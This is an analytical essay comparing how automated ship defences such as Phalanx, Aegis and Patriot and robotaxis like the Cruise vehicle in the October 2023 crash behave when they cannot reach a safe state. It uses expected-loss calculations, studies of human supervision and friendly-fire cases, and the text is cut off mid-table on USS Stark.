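On these assumptions, manual control is good enough against one slower missile, but fails against one faster missile or several slower ones. A crew that took 40 seconds to deal with each slower missile, one at a time, could launch at two within 84 seconds but not at a third. Galluch likewise thought manual control worked well against one or two threats, but that a watch of ten or twelve people could miss missiles if they were also directing fighters and fighting off patrol boats.

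In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, an interview with Army AL&T, Scharre argued that such threats are so fast that defences must react automatically, under a supervisor who can turn the system off. By his count in 2016, at least 30 countries had defences with such a mode. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System can either recommend an engagement or fire by itself, according to the naval training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. It is doubtful whether a supervisor can do much in the last few seconds. Scharre describes giving an inattentive driver the chance to grab the wheel in fast, dense traffic as "merely the illusion of control", and supervising 5 seconds of Phalanx fire is probably similar.

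Under this time budget, holding fire becomes riskier with every second of the missile's approach. A crew that detects the slower missile at the horizon can study it for 40 seconds and it will still be 13 kilometres away, so waiting at first adds little risk. By 1.5 kilometres, the crew has no time to reverse a decision to hold fire, and the argument for waiting fails.

### What each choice costs

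The earlier rule for when to fire assumed that a shot always stops a real missile. No weapon is that reliable, so let *k* be the probability that the shot works. As before, *p* is the probability that the track is a missile, *H* the harm if the missile hits, and *W* the harm of a wrongful engagement. Assume that the crew has no second chance. The expected losses are then

- holding fire: *pH*
- firing: (1 − *p*)*W* + *p*(1 − *k*)*H*.

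The first part of the cost of firing applies if the track is an airliner or a friendly aircraft, and the second applies if it is a missile and the shot fails. Suppose, for illustration, that *H* is 100, *W* is 30 and *k* is 0.7. These numbers do not describe any real weapon.

| Chance that the track is a missile (*p*) | Expected loss from holding fire | Expected loss from firing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 30 |
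| 0.2 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 30 |

The cost of firing is the same in every row only because *W* and (1 − *k*)*H* both happen to be 30.

Suppose that a state counts as safe if its expected loss is at most 5. Holding fire meets that standard when *p* is 0.05 or less, and firing never meets it. When *p* is higher than 0.05, the crew have no acceptable option, which is what the claim that point defence has no safe state means.

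Stated this way, the claim applies in fewer situations than its supporters sometimes suggest. In peacetime, nearly every track a warship meets is an airliner, a fishing boat or something else harmless, so *p* is far below 0.05 and holding fire is nearly safe. Galluch could therefore sail for months without active doctrine. The claim becomes true when an attack becomes likely, but the crew may not know that this has happened. If they think *p* is 0.05 when it is really 0.6, they will believe they are in a safe state until the missile hits.

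The lack of a safe state also doesn't mean that a crew in doubt should fire. When *p* is 0.2, the loss is 20 from holding fire and 30 from firing, so holding fire is the better choice even though neither is safe.

Setting the two losses equal gives the point at which firing becomes the better choice:

*p* > *W* / (*kH* + *W*).

With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.3. If damage to the gun cut *k* to 0.3, the threshold would rise to 0.5, assuming the gun could still hit something as large and slow as an airliner. A crew should be less willing to fire a gun that probably won't stop the missile, because the risk to the airliner is the same and the benefit is smaller. If *k* is zero, firing can never do better than holding fire, although the ship is in as much danger as ever. A broken gun is therefore a reason to hold fire, but an unfamiliar radar return only makes *p* harder to judge, which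 is not in general a reason to fire or to hold fire.

Reducing *W* changes the answer more. If the crew know that the nearby airspace is empty and *W* falls to 3, the threshold drops to about 0.04. Designers can get part of this benefit by holding fire only in some directions. Scharre describes an American system called C-RAM, which defends bases against rockets, artillery and mortars. It automatically creates a sector around each friendly aircraft in which it will not engage, and a person also checks each target before it fires. The gun can still defend the base from other directions, but it would not stop a rocket that arrived through the aircraft's sector. The formula also leaves out the harm that stray rounds could do when the gun fires at a real target.

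### Failing safe and failing deadly

A designer must decide in advance what a supervised weapon will do if it loses contact with its operator. Scharre calls the weapon fail-safe if it then stops engaging targets and fail-deadly if it continues on its own. For uncrewed vehicles he adds a middle category, "fail-dangerous", in which the vehicle attacks only targets people have already approved but may use limited force to defend itself.

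Scharre mostly worries about weapons that fail to stop. He measures risk by "damage potential", the damage a failing system could do before a person corrects it. This is higher for a car in a crowded street than for one on a closed track, and higher for a weapon with a deep magazine than for one with a single shot. The measure leaves out any harm the weapon would have prevented, so stopping nearly always looks good. Scharre partly allows for this in a footnote, where he accepts that a fail-deadly design may sometimes carry less overall risk to friendly forces. The footnote supports the second view only in part, because it doesn't cover the risk to civilians such as the passengers of a passing airliner.

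A fail-deadly weapon is fail-operational only if it can still do its job after the failure. If Phalanx loses its link to the remote panel but its radars and software work normally, it can still do its job, so letting it continue is a fail-operational response. If the link works but the radar returns are unlike anything in the tests, Phalanx can continue, but nobody knows whether it is still doing its job. The ship would need a second, independent way to tell a missile from an airliner, just as a steer-by-wire car needs a second motor to keep steering when one fails.

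The electro-optical sensor on the current version of Phalanx might provide part of this, because bad radar data doesn't necessarily affect a camera. But the U.S. Navy added the sensor mainly to deal with small boats, helicopters and drones, and a crew can't learn much from a camera in 5 seconds.

In his interview, Scharre rejected the idea that existing Aegis modes are a precedent for weapons that hunt for targets on their own. He argued that the real equivalent would be to set a ship to Auto-Special, point it towards enemy territory and have everyone get off. That would remove the people who could turn the system off. It would also remove most of the reason for automatic fire, since *H* would no longer include the crew. If *H* fell from 100 to 20 and nothing else changed, the threshold for firing would rise from 0.3 to 0.68. The second view is therefore strongest for a crewed ship, where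 the people who might die if the gun doesn't fire can also switch it off.

### The Pentagon's memo on delay

American officials now apply similar reasoning to the approval of counter-drone weapons. A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 requires approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk, according to the department's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that a new version, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections mostly concerned which lawyers coordinate the reviews. In effect, officials must now record something like *pH*, the expected harm from doing nothing, as well as the harm from acting.

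The approvals are permission to operate and connect systems, access to radio spectrum, weapons safety reviews and legal reviews. The memo does not change the rules for firing, so it gives a commander who sees a drone over a base no new authority to shoot it down. Commanders' authority over American bases comes from a separate December 2025 policy. That policy leaves them discretion to defend their airspace, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*.

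The timescales are also very different. Lawyers should normally finish a review within 10 days, and a requester who hears nothing for 30 days must notify the secretary's office. People can gather evidence in that time, so an official who refuses a request, unlike the crew facing a missile at 1.5 kilometres, has a second chance to decide.

The memo could still affect engagements indirectly. According to ExecutiveGov, officials will issue interim or conditional approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, and operators can use a system while others finish the longer-term documentation. The memo also bars the military services from reviewing a system's safety a second time for the same use, unless a significant change creates new dangers. Some units may therefore receive weapons with less testing on record, and know less about how often those weapons miss or select the wrong target.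 That may be a reasonable trade-off for a base where hostile drones already appear every week. It is harder to justify at a quiet base beside a civilian airport, where *p* is low, *W* is high and holding fire is close to a real safe state.

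## The view that a stopped car is not safe either

The argument about point defence compared a ship under missile attack with a car on the hard shoulder. People who hold the third view object that this comparison makes the car seem safer than it is. Stopping reduces the risk of a crash but does not remove it, and many cars stop somewhere more dangerous than the shoulder. On this view, a stopped car and a gun that holds fire both leave some danger in place and differ only in how much. Most of the evidence comes from engineers and lawyers who write about cars and make no claim about weapons.

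Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, from flash ice to passengers who interfere violently. They then consider the remote operator who must decide what to do with the stopped car. A car stopped in a motorway lane is usually unsafe because the traffic behind it is moving much faster, but moving the car can make things worse. The operator's connection may drop halfway, the faulty car may swerve into the next lane, or the movement may confuse drivers who expected the car to stay still. They conclude that an operator may have to choose between two unacceptable options, and the second view describes a ship's crew as being in the same position.

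### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for the company, and Cruise (2024) filed the results with a California regulator. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

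| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | A Nissan with a human driver hit the pedestrian, who had crossed against the signal and paused in its lane |
| 0.78 s before | She landed in the robotaxi's lane; this was the last moment at which braking could have avoided her |
| 0.25 s before | The robotaxi began to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s after | Its left front wheel ran over her |
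| 1.78 s after | It stopped |
| 1.83 s after | It moved off again to find a different stopping place |
| 5.8 s after | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s after | It came to rest, having reached 12 km/h with her underneath |

Braking slowed the car by less than 1 km/h before the impact. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, so the second movement matters most here.

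After a collision, the software could trigger an emergency stop or a less severe response called an "outermost lane stop". It triggered the second because it had classified the crash as a side impact. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors the software relied on could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software kept searching for a better place to stop.

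The move was very probably an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. In the published analysis, Cruise blacked out the name of a manoeuvre that lets the car reposition itself to "a Minimal Risk Condition (MRC) away from active traffic". In the next sentence, Exponent explains that it reviewed the design documents because the outermost lane stop was a key event in the crash, so the manoeuvre and the stop are very likely related.

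In Exponent's timeline, the dragging began when the car left the place where it had stopped, which doesn't support the claim in *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) that a sudden stop caused the extra harm. The crash still supports the third view, because the car left a stop in a live lane for one that its software rated as better, and in doing so hurt someone the software was no longer tracking. Exponent noted that an attentive driver would have known they had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

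### Crashes from behind

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, is one of the few authors who compare the two technologies directly. She is an engineering professor and a former US Navy fighter pilot, and she wrote the analysis for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. She sorts robotaxi crashes in California in 2023 into four groups:

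| Group | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Possible false detections | 50% |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% |
| Missed detections | 10% |
| Planning mistakes | 7% |

In the largest group of crashes, other vehicles rear-ended a robotaxi. Cummings argues that the robotaxis had braked hard for obstacles that did not exist and surprised the drivers behind them. The crash counts alone do not establish this, because a driver can also hit a robotaxi that braked for something real or braked gently. Her label for the group includes the word "possible", and she accepts that nobody knows what causes the false detections, although shadows and low sun are candidates.

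She also points out that only about 30 per cent of crashes by human drivers are of this kind. Her analysis does not give the total number of crashes, however, so these shares do not show how often robotaxis are hit from behind. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 30 of them from behind. If robotaxis covering the same distance had the same 30 but avoided 40 of the other 70, half of their crashes would be from behind, even though they would be hit from behind no more often than human drivers.

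Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, who designed an emergency stopping system for cars with sudden failures, warn that full braking may cause a rear-end collision or a loss of traction. They add that with any other constant level of braking, there is also a considerable risk that the car will not reach a true safe state.

Cummings expects AI in weapons to have similar reliability problems. The two largest groups of crashes emerged only after companies put the cars on real roads, so she wants militaries to test weapons on physical ranges as well as in simulation. She doesn't argue that cars and weapons are equally hard to stop, and her main example suggests they differ. When a robotaxi detects an obstacle that isn't there, it brakes, and the driver behind may still avoid a collision, whereas a gun in automatic mode would fire at a missile that wasn't there.

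### Robotaxis that get in the way

Even a car that stops without a crash can cause harm by blocking the road. Tandon and colleagues argue that the minimal risk condition relies on the assumptions that a car which moves less is less dangerous and that the traffic around it can adapt. They cite 11 incidents from news reports, hearings and city documents, a sample they call small. It shows that such incidents occur but not how often. One of the 11 involved a food-delivery robot, and four, including the Cruise crash, involved cars that moved when they should have stayed still or kept away.

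*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says that emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of interference by robotaxis, and that the fire department later put the number at 74. None definitively led to harm to a person, which is somewhat reassuring. But this kind of harm is hard to prove, because a patient who dies after an ambulance arrives three minutes late might have died anyway.

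Tandon and colleagues describe a more serious case from Austin, Texas, in 2026. A shooting had killed three people and put 14 in hospital. A robotaxi stopped in the road near the scene and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until responders steered the robotaxi out of the way. As with the ship's gun, the main danger came from outside the machine.

Several cars may also stop at once. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of North Beach in San Francisco and blocked access to them. Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that during a power cut in the city in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis appeared to stop in junctions and live lanes, and some blocked others. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, but many had asked remote staff to confirm what to do, and the requests had piled up.

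Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warned that a power cut or a faulty software update could affect hundreds of cars at once, because they all share one computer driver. An engineer who assesses each stop separately will miss this risk, because drivers can often get round one stopped car in a narrow street, but ten can close the street.

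Koopman and Widen also argue that people may reject a technology that lowers total harm if it moves risk onto a particular group. A robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance may protect its passengers while putting the ambulance's patient at risk.

### Better and worse places to stop

Since stops vary so much, some critics want to grade them. Smith, a legal scholar who also wrote the earlier critique for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, adds that if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a car can reach, any system that can stop by itself qualifies as Level 4, and Level 3 disappears.

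Smith's expected condition requires, at a minimum, that the car stop outside an active lane unless the road, or some part of the car other than the automated system, prevents it. A car whose driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic can therefore meet the standard by stopping where it is, but the car that lost its sensors when it hit a deer cannot, because the sensors are part of the automated system. Smith admits that the boundary is hard to draw. For example, it is unclear whether a brake actuator belongs to the automated system. He would arguably classify a robotaxi as Level 3 if it paused in an active lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not have paused.

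Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, argue that cars need a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because faults differ so much. Cruise used such a hierarchy, with five degraded states. A car with a trivial fault could finish its shift, and one with a more serious fault completed its trip and then returned for repair. In the third state, the car pulled over at the side of the road. In the fourth, it slowed down while avoiding places such as junctions, and in the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane. Cars that had lost more capability were therefore likely to stop in worse places.

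Kröger and Brettin report that, for Gyllenhammar and colleagues, whether a condition is acceptable depends on how often cars end up in it, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves the situation. A simple way to combine these is

*R* = *f* × *r* × *t*,

where *f* is the number of stops in a given period, *r* the risk per minute in that position and *t* the average number of minutes until the stop ends. If a minute in a live lane is 20 times as risky as a minute on the shoulder, a two-minute stop in the lane carries a risk of 40 units and an hour on the shoulder carries 60. Prompt help can therefore matter more than the choice of position. It also explains why the power cut was so troublesome: *f* and *t* rose together, because the same staff had to deal with all the requests.

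Regulators have accepted that a car may stop in its lane. UN Regulation 157 has covered automated lane-keeping systems since 2021. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, in its own lane if necessary. It should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

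The original version of the regulation applied at speeds up to 60 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 167 metres during the 10 seconds and another 35 metres while braking, which takes about 14 seconds in total. In that time, a missile at 300 metres a second would travel more than 4 kilometres. The rule also relies on the car being able to keep driving safely while it waits for a response, which makes its fallback partly fail-operational.

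### A difference of degree or of kind

The third view is right that some stopped cars are not in a safe state. But the Cruise crash also shows that most cars have a safe option, which the ship lacks. After its first stop, the robotaxi could have stayed put or pulled over, and its software did not detect the person underneath. The table gives invented values for the further harm from each choice. The ship's values come from the earlier example, where a state counted as safe if its expected loss was at most 5.

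| Choice | Loss if nobody is under the car, or the track is an airliner | Loss if somebody is under the car, or the track is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi stays put | 3 | 3 |
| Robotaxi pulls over | 1 | 80 |
| Ship holds fire | 0 | 100 |
| Ship fires | 30 | 30 |

A robotaxi that stays put meets the standard whether or not anyone is underneath, so its software doesn't have to detect a person there. The ship's crew have to identify the track, because each of their options exceeds 5 in at least one column. This looks like a difference in kind, because a machine that cannot interpret its surroundings needs an option that is acceptable whatever the facts are.

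In some situations, though, a car and a ship differ only in degree. On a fast motorway, the harm from staying put might be 20 instead of 3, and then the car has no acceptable option either. Kröger and Brettin's operator can face that choice, and so can a robotaxi in front of an ambulance.

A stopped car usually differs within minutes from a ship that holds fire at a real missile, because the danger mostly falls with time for the car and grows for the ship. Once a car has stopped, its hazard lights warn other drivers, the police can close the lane, and somebody can tow it or, as in Austin, steer it away. Kröger and Brettin caution, however, that even a stop on the shoulder may become unsafe as traffic changes, so somebody should end the stop quickly.

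Smith's minimum standard leads to the same conclusion. When a working robotaxi blocks a junction, an engineer can usually name a better place where a better system would have stopped. A better target recogniser would help the ship's crew decide whether to fire, but with a missile 6 kilometres away it would not give them a state in which they could safely wait.

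## The view that the fallback lies outside the weapon

A ship may have a safe state even if one of its guns does not. Supporters of the fourth view compare this to the limp steering motor, which was harmless because a second motor kept steering the car. If the gun's crew hold fire, another weapon or a decoy may still stop the missile. The gun might also keep working with reduced functions, or a person might take over the decision.

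The comparison with the Cruise robotaxi suggests that a ship has a safe state only if its crew has an option that keeps the risk acceptable whether the track is a missile or an airliner. If somebody still has to identify the track first, the fallback only postpones the choice or passes it to someone else.

### Leaving a doubtful shot to a later layer

Large warships usually have several layers of defence. Long-range missiles engage an attacker first, followed by shorter-range missiles and finally guns such as Phalanx. Ships also carry jammers to blind or mislead a missile's radar, and decoys to draw the missile away.

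Suppose the crew of the long-range missiles doubt a track. Let *k*₁ be the chance that their shot would stop a real missile, and *k*₂ the chance that the later layers would. As before, *p* is the probability that the track is a missile, *H* the harm if it hits and *W* the harm of a wrongful engagement. Assume that the crew will know what the track is by the time it reaches the later layers. The expected losses are then

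- holding fire for now: *p*(1 − *k*₂)*H*
- firing at once: (1 − *p*)*W* + *p*(1 − *k*₁)(1 − *k*₂)*H*.

Firing at once does less harm when

*p* > *W* / (*k*₁(1 − *k*₂)*H* + *W*).

The table uses the earlier invented values, with *H* at 100, *W* at 30 and *k*₁ at 0.7.

| Chance that later layers stop a real missile (*k*₂) | Fire at once if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 |
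| 0.9 | 0.81 |

The better the later layers are, the surer the crew should be before they fire. The last layer has nothing behind it, so *k*₂ is zero and the threshold is 0.30, the same as for a ship with only one gun. Damage control can still reduce *H*, for instance by containing fires, but it can't stop the missile.

Waiting helps only if the crew learn more about the track's identity in the meantime. With *p* at 0.5 and *k*₂ at 0.8, waiting has an expected loss of 10 if the identity becomes clear in time, against 18 for firing at once. If it stays unclear, the inner layer has to fire on the same evidence, and the expected loss from waiting rises to 25. The airliner is then in as much danger as before, and the ship has given up one of its shots. A crew can therefore reasonably leave a doubtful shot to a later layer when a transponder reply, a radio call or a fighter pilot is likely to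 identify the track in time.

The calculation also treats the layers as independent. If the outer layer misses 30 per cent of missiles and the inner layers miss 20 per cent, only 6 per cent get past both. But if every layer depends on one radar that fails to detect one missile in twenty, about 11 per cent get through. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, gives a similar warning about complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. It cites Chernobyl and the loss of two space shuttles as catastrophes that happened despite multiple redundancies.

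A missile that flies just above the sea also leaves the layers less time to act. A slower missile takes 84 seconds to arrive from the horizon, and all the layers have to operate within that time. An aircraft or another ship may give earlier warning.

### Decoys, jamming and manoeuvre

Decoys help the crew in a different way, because launching one in response to an airliner does almost no harm. If *W* is 1 and the decoy has an even chance of drawing off a real missile, the threshold for using it is about 0.02. The crew can therefore launch decoys on a slight suspicion without firing the gun.

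This is the ship's closest equivalent to a car's hard shoulder, because it is a reasonable choice whatever the track turns out to be. Whether it is good enough depends on how well the decoys work. Without the gun, decoys and jamming would have to defeat 95 per cent of missiles to keep the expected loss within the earlier limit of 5 if an attack was certain, and 90 per cent if *p* was one half. Navies generally keep the real figures secret, and missile designers work hard to make decoys fail.

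A missile diverted from one ship may hit another. During the Falklands War in May 1982, British warships launched chaff, clouds of metal strips that reflect radar, against incoming Exocet missiles. The chaff probably saved the warships, but the missiles hit a nearby container ship, the Atlantic Conveyor, and twelve people died. A crew using decoys has to consider nearby ships as well as its own.

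Manoeuvring adds a little to a ship's defence. A ship moving at 15 metres a second covers 300 metres in 20 seconds, which is too little to escape a guided missile but may be enough to put some distance between the ship and a decoy, or to turn the ship so that more of its guns can fire.

### Carrying on with reduced functions

A crew that distrusts the target recogniser can restrict the gun instead of switching it off. If airliners pass only to the north, the crew can stop it from firing into a 30-degree sector there. If attacks were equally likely from every direction, the gun would not fire at one in twelve of them. But an attacker who has noticed the airliners will probably come from the north.

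The crew can also tighten the criteria for speed or heading. A higher minimum speed excludes slower missiles. A heading rule might require the track to be on course to pass within 200 metres of the ship. At a distance of 6 kilometres, this allows a deviation of only about 2 degrees, which excludes most airliners, but also a missile that weaves as it approaches or one aimed at the next ship.

Another degraded mode replaces the learned recogniser with simple rules, such as firing only at tracks that fly low, fast and straight at the ship. Engineers can test the rules at each boundary, and the crew can see why a track met them. But a friendly jet coming in low may also meet them, and the rules don't help if a damaged radar gives the wrong speed and height.

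Simple rules can also be used outside the conditions in which they were validated. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes a case from his decades as a US Army engineering psychologist working on Patriot, the Army's ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Patriot's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where misidentification is much more likely. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that its algorithms were too "brittle" for ordinary air threats, meaning that they handled ambiguous cases badly.

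Patriot also shows why designers need to build reduced modes in advance. Its automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. After the first of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, commanders improvised by leaving the system in automatic mode and putting the launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before firing. In the next incident, an officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, and that was enough for the system to fire. An automated car, by contrast, cannot leave a minimal risk manoeuvre on its own.

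### Why redundancy works for landing an aircraft

An airliner landing in fog can't stop either, so engineers have made some automatic landing systems fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault. In one common design, three autopilots compare their outputs, so two can outvote a faulty one. If a fault appears above a set height, often about 30 metres, the pilots usually climb away and try again. Below that height, the remaining autopilots finish the landing.

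Simultaneous failures are rare when faults are independent. If each of three autopilots fails once in a thousand landings, two or more fail on the same landing about three times in a million (3 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³). Aegis has backups for the same reason.

Identical backup recognisers don't help with an unfamiliar target, because they all give the same wrong label and a vote among them doesn't catch the error. Identical backups also failed together on the first Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996. Its two inertial reference units, which measured its motion, ran the same software from the older Ariane 4, and neither could handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. They shut down within a tenth of a second of each other.

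Airports also keep the landing system within the conditions it was validated for. The runway doesn't move, staff keep vehicles away from the radio beams that guide the aircraft, and hardly anyone has a reason to imitate a runway. A navy can't control the conditions around a ship under attack in this way.

### Scharre's case for a human fail-safe

If copies of the software all make the same mistake, a person might catch it because people think differently from the software. Scharre distinguishes three jobs that people do with today's weapons: operating them, making moral judgements about force, and stopping them when they fail or when circumstances change. He expects automation to take over much of the operating, but thinks the other two jobs will be far harder to automate because people can respond flexibly to situations nobody planned for.

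He begins with the claim that every complex system eventually fails. A weapon that wrongly engages friendly aircraft could go on doing so until its magazine is empty, and others of the same type might do the same. Even a weapon with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of friendly fire in each encounter could cause hundreds of accidents in a campaign with millions of encounters.

A person who approves each shot separates one engagement from the next. Scharre compares the C-RAM operator, who checks each target, to a stock-market circuit breaker. He accepts that the people involved in the 2003 Patriot incidents did not prevent them, but credits them with stopping the system before it shot down more aircraft.

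This is a good argument for being able to stop a weapon after its first mistake. It is weaker for a ship that faces one track for 20 seconds, where the first decision may be the only one. Scharre similarly concedes that a person can usually improve a chess computer's play, but adds nothing and may introduce errors when each move must take 30 to 60 seconds. He likens this to people supervising defences against mass missile attacks. He also notes that an aircraft may not be safe immediately when pilots take over from an autopilot.

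### How well people supervise a machine

Hawley is more pessimistic because he has watched people try. After the 2003 incidents, a general asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks expecting this of anyone is unrealistic. A person who has only been monitoring notices abnormal events later and takes longer to act than one who has been in control.

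Operators' skills also fade, and Hawley (1994) had already warned in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* that those who rarely control a system by hand may be unable to do so quickly when needed. Simulators only partly help, because it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they would have to intervene. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He still supports high automation against large missile attacks, where a crew that trusts the system too little may interfere and let missiles through.

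Patriot personnel seem to agree that understanding the system is important. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators, who ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works as the most harmful of eight problems. The operators had an average of 2.9 years' experience, compared with 13 for the trainers. Accepting the system's recommendations uncritically ranked near the bottom, although the technical specialists worried about it more than the others did. The groups were too small to prove anything, but the people most likely to overtrust a machine may also be worse than others at noticing that they do.

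In a controlled experiment described in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985) asked 24 people recruited from schools and universities to identify simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each aircraft took about a minute to come within range. The computer relied on four clues, each right 60 per cent of the time. The participants could also learn to use a fifth, the aircraft's position on the screen, which was right 76 per cent of the time.

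Each participant worked under three arrangements. In the manual arrangement, the participant identified every aircraft. In the override arrangement, the computer labelled every aircraft and the participant could reverse its labels. In the screening arrangement, the computer labelled the clear cases and left those with conflicting clues to the participant. The table covers the hardest cases, in which the computer's four clues were evenly split. It shows how often the final decision was the best one given all five clues.

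| Load | Manual | Override | Screening | Computer alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light: a new aircraft every 11 seconds | 74.6% | 71.7% | 72.2% | 50% |
| Heavy: a new aircraft every 4 seconds | 61.3% | 64.5% | 70.9% | 50% |

People improved on the computer in every condition, which supports Scharre's view. But they had a clue that the computer lacked, and a ship's crew watching the same radar track as the recogniser may have no such clue. Override, the closest of the three conditions to supervising an automatic weapon, lost about a third of its advantage over the computer under heavy load, while screening lost almost none. The gap between override and screening under heavy load could be due to chance (*p* = 0.074), but the gap between manual and screening probably was not.

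Even the best decisions were often wrong, because the fifth clue was wrong about a quarter of the time. Under heavy load, the override figure of 64.5 per cent corresponds to about 58 per cent correct identifications. In a weapon, screening would also fail to alert people to a decoy that the recogniser mislabelled with high confidence, because it sends them only the cases in which the computer's clues conflict.

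People also notice some automation errors more readily than others. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 participants monitored several automated displays that were between 70 and 95 per cent reliable. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse when they were busier. If the same holds at sea, a supervisor is more likely to stop a shot at an airliner than to notice a missile that the system has failed to flag.

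Extra time doesn't necessarily prevent overtrust. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had unlimited time to say which mark it had carried. A humanoid robot that had told them it could make mistakes then gave an opinion, which was actually random. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent.

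If the participants had switched just as often whether or not they had been right, accuracy would have fallen to about 46 per cent, so they kept some of their judgement. As Holbrook and colleagues say, the task did not imitate real military targeting. The result is still discouraging for the obvious safeguard of making operators commit to an answer before they see the machine's, because the participants had done this.

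### How much time a takeover needs

The same difficulty affects drivers and pilots. In Breaking Defense, the journalist Freedburg (2017) grouped Patriot missiles with Tesla cars and Airbus jets as systems that had killed people because their operators couldn't switch quickly enough from monitoring to control. More capable automation may make the switch harder. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that automated aids improved performance on a supervisory task, but that people who had used the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual control.

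UN Regulation 157 normally gives a driver at least 10 seconds to respond. In the air-defence experiment, people coped well when a new aircraft appeared every 11 seconds. They did less well with one every 4 seconds, unless the computer picked out the difficult cases. The participants were already watching the screen and had nothing else to do, so a crew at the end of a quiet night would probably need longer.

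An alert member of a ship's crew probably has enough time to take over and make a useful decision in the 84 seconds before a slower missile arrives. In the 25 seconds before a faster one arrives, a takeover is possible but doubtful. In the last 5 seconds, a person can do little except let the gun fire or stop it.

A car also stops if its driver fails to take over, whereas a ship's gun does whatever its designers chose in advance if the crew doesn't respond. The designers made that choice without knowing what the gun would be tracking.

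### Which fallbacks are stable

Decoys and jamming come closest to a stable condition, because they can protect a ship without the crew having to identify the track. If they are effective enough, the crew can hold the gun's fire and remain at an accepted level of risk. This may last for minutes, until the decoys run out, whereas a car can spend hours on the hard shoulder. The missiles and guns in later layers of defence give the crew more time to identify the track, but they can also hit an airliner, so the crew faces the same choice at the last layer.

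Reduced modes leave part of the decision to the officers who set the limits. This is often an improvement, because they may have weeks to think about it. But the gun still depends on correct identification within those limits, and the ship has to do without it outside them.

A human takeover passes the choice to a person, who can choose better than the machine given enough time and some information it lacks, but who may have neither. After the second friendly-fire incident in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get approval. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

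## What holding fire and firing have cost in real engagements

The calculations so far have used invented losses, but losses from a few real engagements help to settle whether holding fire ever carries little risk when a crew believes it is under threat. The crew of the frigate USS Stark held fire in 1987, and 37 of them died. American crews mistakenly shot down an airliner in 1988, a British and an American jet in 2003, and a jet from their own carrier group in 2024.

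### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, Stark was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf when an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit it with two Exocet missiles. Accounts of the ship's defences differ. The most reliable is Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with his opinions blacked out. It gives these local times:

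| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | The Phalanx operator left for the toilet without telling the tactical action officer, who was running the operations room |
| 20:57 | The captain left the bridge for his cabin |
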